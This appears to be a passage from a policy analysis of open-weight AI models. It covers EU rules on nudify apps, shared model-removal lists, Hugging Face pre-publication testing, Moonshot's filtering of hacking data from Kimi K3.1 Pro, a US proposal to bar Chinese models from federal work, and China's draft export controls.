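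Closing a site doesn't remove the model behind it. At least two of the sites send photographs to a model that they label as Qwen, which anyone can download. It is unclear whether the ban covers people who publish the weights of such models. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog, Alexandersson (2026) explains that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems, but that publishing weights alone may not count as providing a system. The answer could depend largely on whether adding an adapter is a "significant technical modification". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

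The Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop these apps from spreading. Ding and colleagues favor targeting more than individual apps, because when one disappears, another soon replaces it. They identify 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes, including search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal duty for hosting companies, payment firms and domain registrars to prevent the abuse, and for search engines to drop every result for a site that authorities have seized. Searches for all 720 members of the European Parliament found leftover results for 26 of them on sites that were already gone. Under such duties, cautious companies might also cut off lawful adult or artistic services.

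### Shared removal lists and checks before publication

When one hosting site deletes a model, it could tell other sites to look for copies. StopNCII.org does something similar for intimate images. It lets people create a digital fingerprint of an image, which participating platforms use to find copies without seeing the original. There does not seem to be an established equivalent for AI models.

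Even a simple shared list of names would catch some copies. Lin and colleagues found a third of models on other sites under the same makers' names. Renamed copies would be harder to find, and compressing a model changes its exact fingerprint. Archives that preserve deleted models would probably refuse to take part. A shared list would also spread mistakes. If one site wrongly banned a medical or security model, it could be removed everywhere.

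Checking a model before publication can work better than deleting it afterward, because nobody outside has the file yet. Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code, but those scans don't test what a model will produce. Testing every model would be a huge job, because the number of public models on the site grew by about 2,500 a day in the first seven months of 2026.

Hugging Face could test fewer models by waiting until they start to become popular. About 1.5 percent of the site's models account for nearly all downloads, so if the same is true of new ones, it would have to test fewer than 40 a day. That would miss adapters that imitate one private person, which can do serious harm with a handful of downloads. Hugging Face would therefore need to check image adapters before anyone could download them. Uploaders whose adapters failed could still post them on another site, but casual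 users would be less likely to find them there.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers of open-weight models have the most control before they publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

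The model does not seem to have lost much general ability. On 3 December it led open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Users therefore had little reason to choose a less restricted model.

Such measures lower k, the relative harm of less supervised use. If harm were proportional to the hacking score, Moonshot's removal would lower a k of 5 to about 4.5. In the invented example used for the break-even condition, total harm would then rise by about 7 percent instead of 10. The real effect could be smaller, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

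Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data should protect for longer than training the model to refuse. Fine-tuning can quickly undo a refusal, but somebody has to teach a model material it never learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out material about a whole scientific field can give durable protection, and that several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. Filtering works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. One team's filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

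Hacking is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining score suggests that a model can learn most of what the test requires from ordinary programming material. Removing more of that material might make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws.

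Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model. A gap like this gives a developer a last chance to see how people use a model and change its plans before publishing the weights. Since 4 November, anyone with enough computing power has been able to fine-tune the model on the missing material, though it is unclear how much of the lost skill that would restore.

### The proposal to bar Chinese models from US federal work

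On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

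Most contractors would probably switch to American models, and those that replaced a private copy of Qwen with a hosted service would come under more outside supervision. Contractors also have a strong reason to comply, because the government knows who they are and can stop paying them.

Some contractors need to run a model themselves, perhaps because they can't send confidential data to a supplier. They could use Muse Spark Open or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but Qwen's small models may be harder to replace, since Interconnects considered the alternatives much worse in early 2026. Unless these alternatives have improved, a ban would leave some contractors with poorer tools or higher costs.

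The easiest way to evade the ban would be to use a Qwen derivative under another name, since it is hard to verify which model a derivative was built from. Some contractors may not know that a product they bought contains a Chinese model. This makes the chairs' warning about slow removal plausible, especially since so many derivatives come from Qwen.

Contractors would likely move mainly to American suppliers, but the effect on the country as a whole is much less certain. The proposal is only a recommendation so far, and companies outside federal work and sensitive infrastructure could keep using the same models.

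### China's draft limits on exports

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but lets foreigners use them through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

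If China stopped releasing new models for download, the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models that people have already downloaded would keep working. Most users would probably keep them at first, then look for something better as they aged. Some would choose open models from other countries. Others would use Chinese hosted services, whose providers can supervise users but answer to Beijing.

A lasting halt to new Qwen releases would test the adaptive-radiation idea better than most withdrawals so far. Qwen is the dominant base for new models, its weights have been widely downloaded, and it would have no official open successor. Outsiders might then produce many forks. But when Llama fell behind, developers mostly moved to Qwen, so replacement by a rival family seems more likely. Meta could be that rival if its licence terms do not deter developers.

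Attackers would also be left with ageing models, which would give defenders time to catch up. That benefit would be smaller if China acted only after a serious incident, because attackers would already have the weights by then. Woodward and Rogoyski say Beijing might change its policy after someone uses Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

People will almost certainly keep using the existing models. It is much harder to predict what would replace future ones, because the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and the final rules may affect few models. If the rules did stop Qwen's releases, developers could still switch quickly, as they did when they left Llama.
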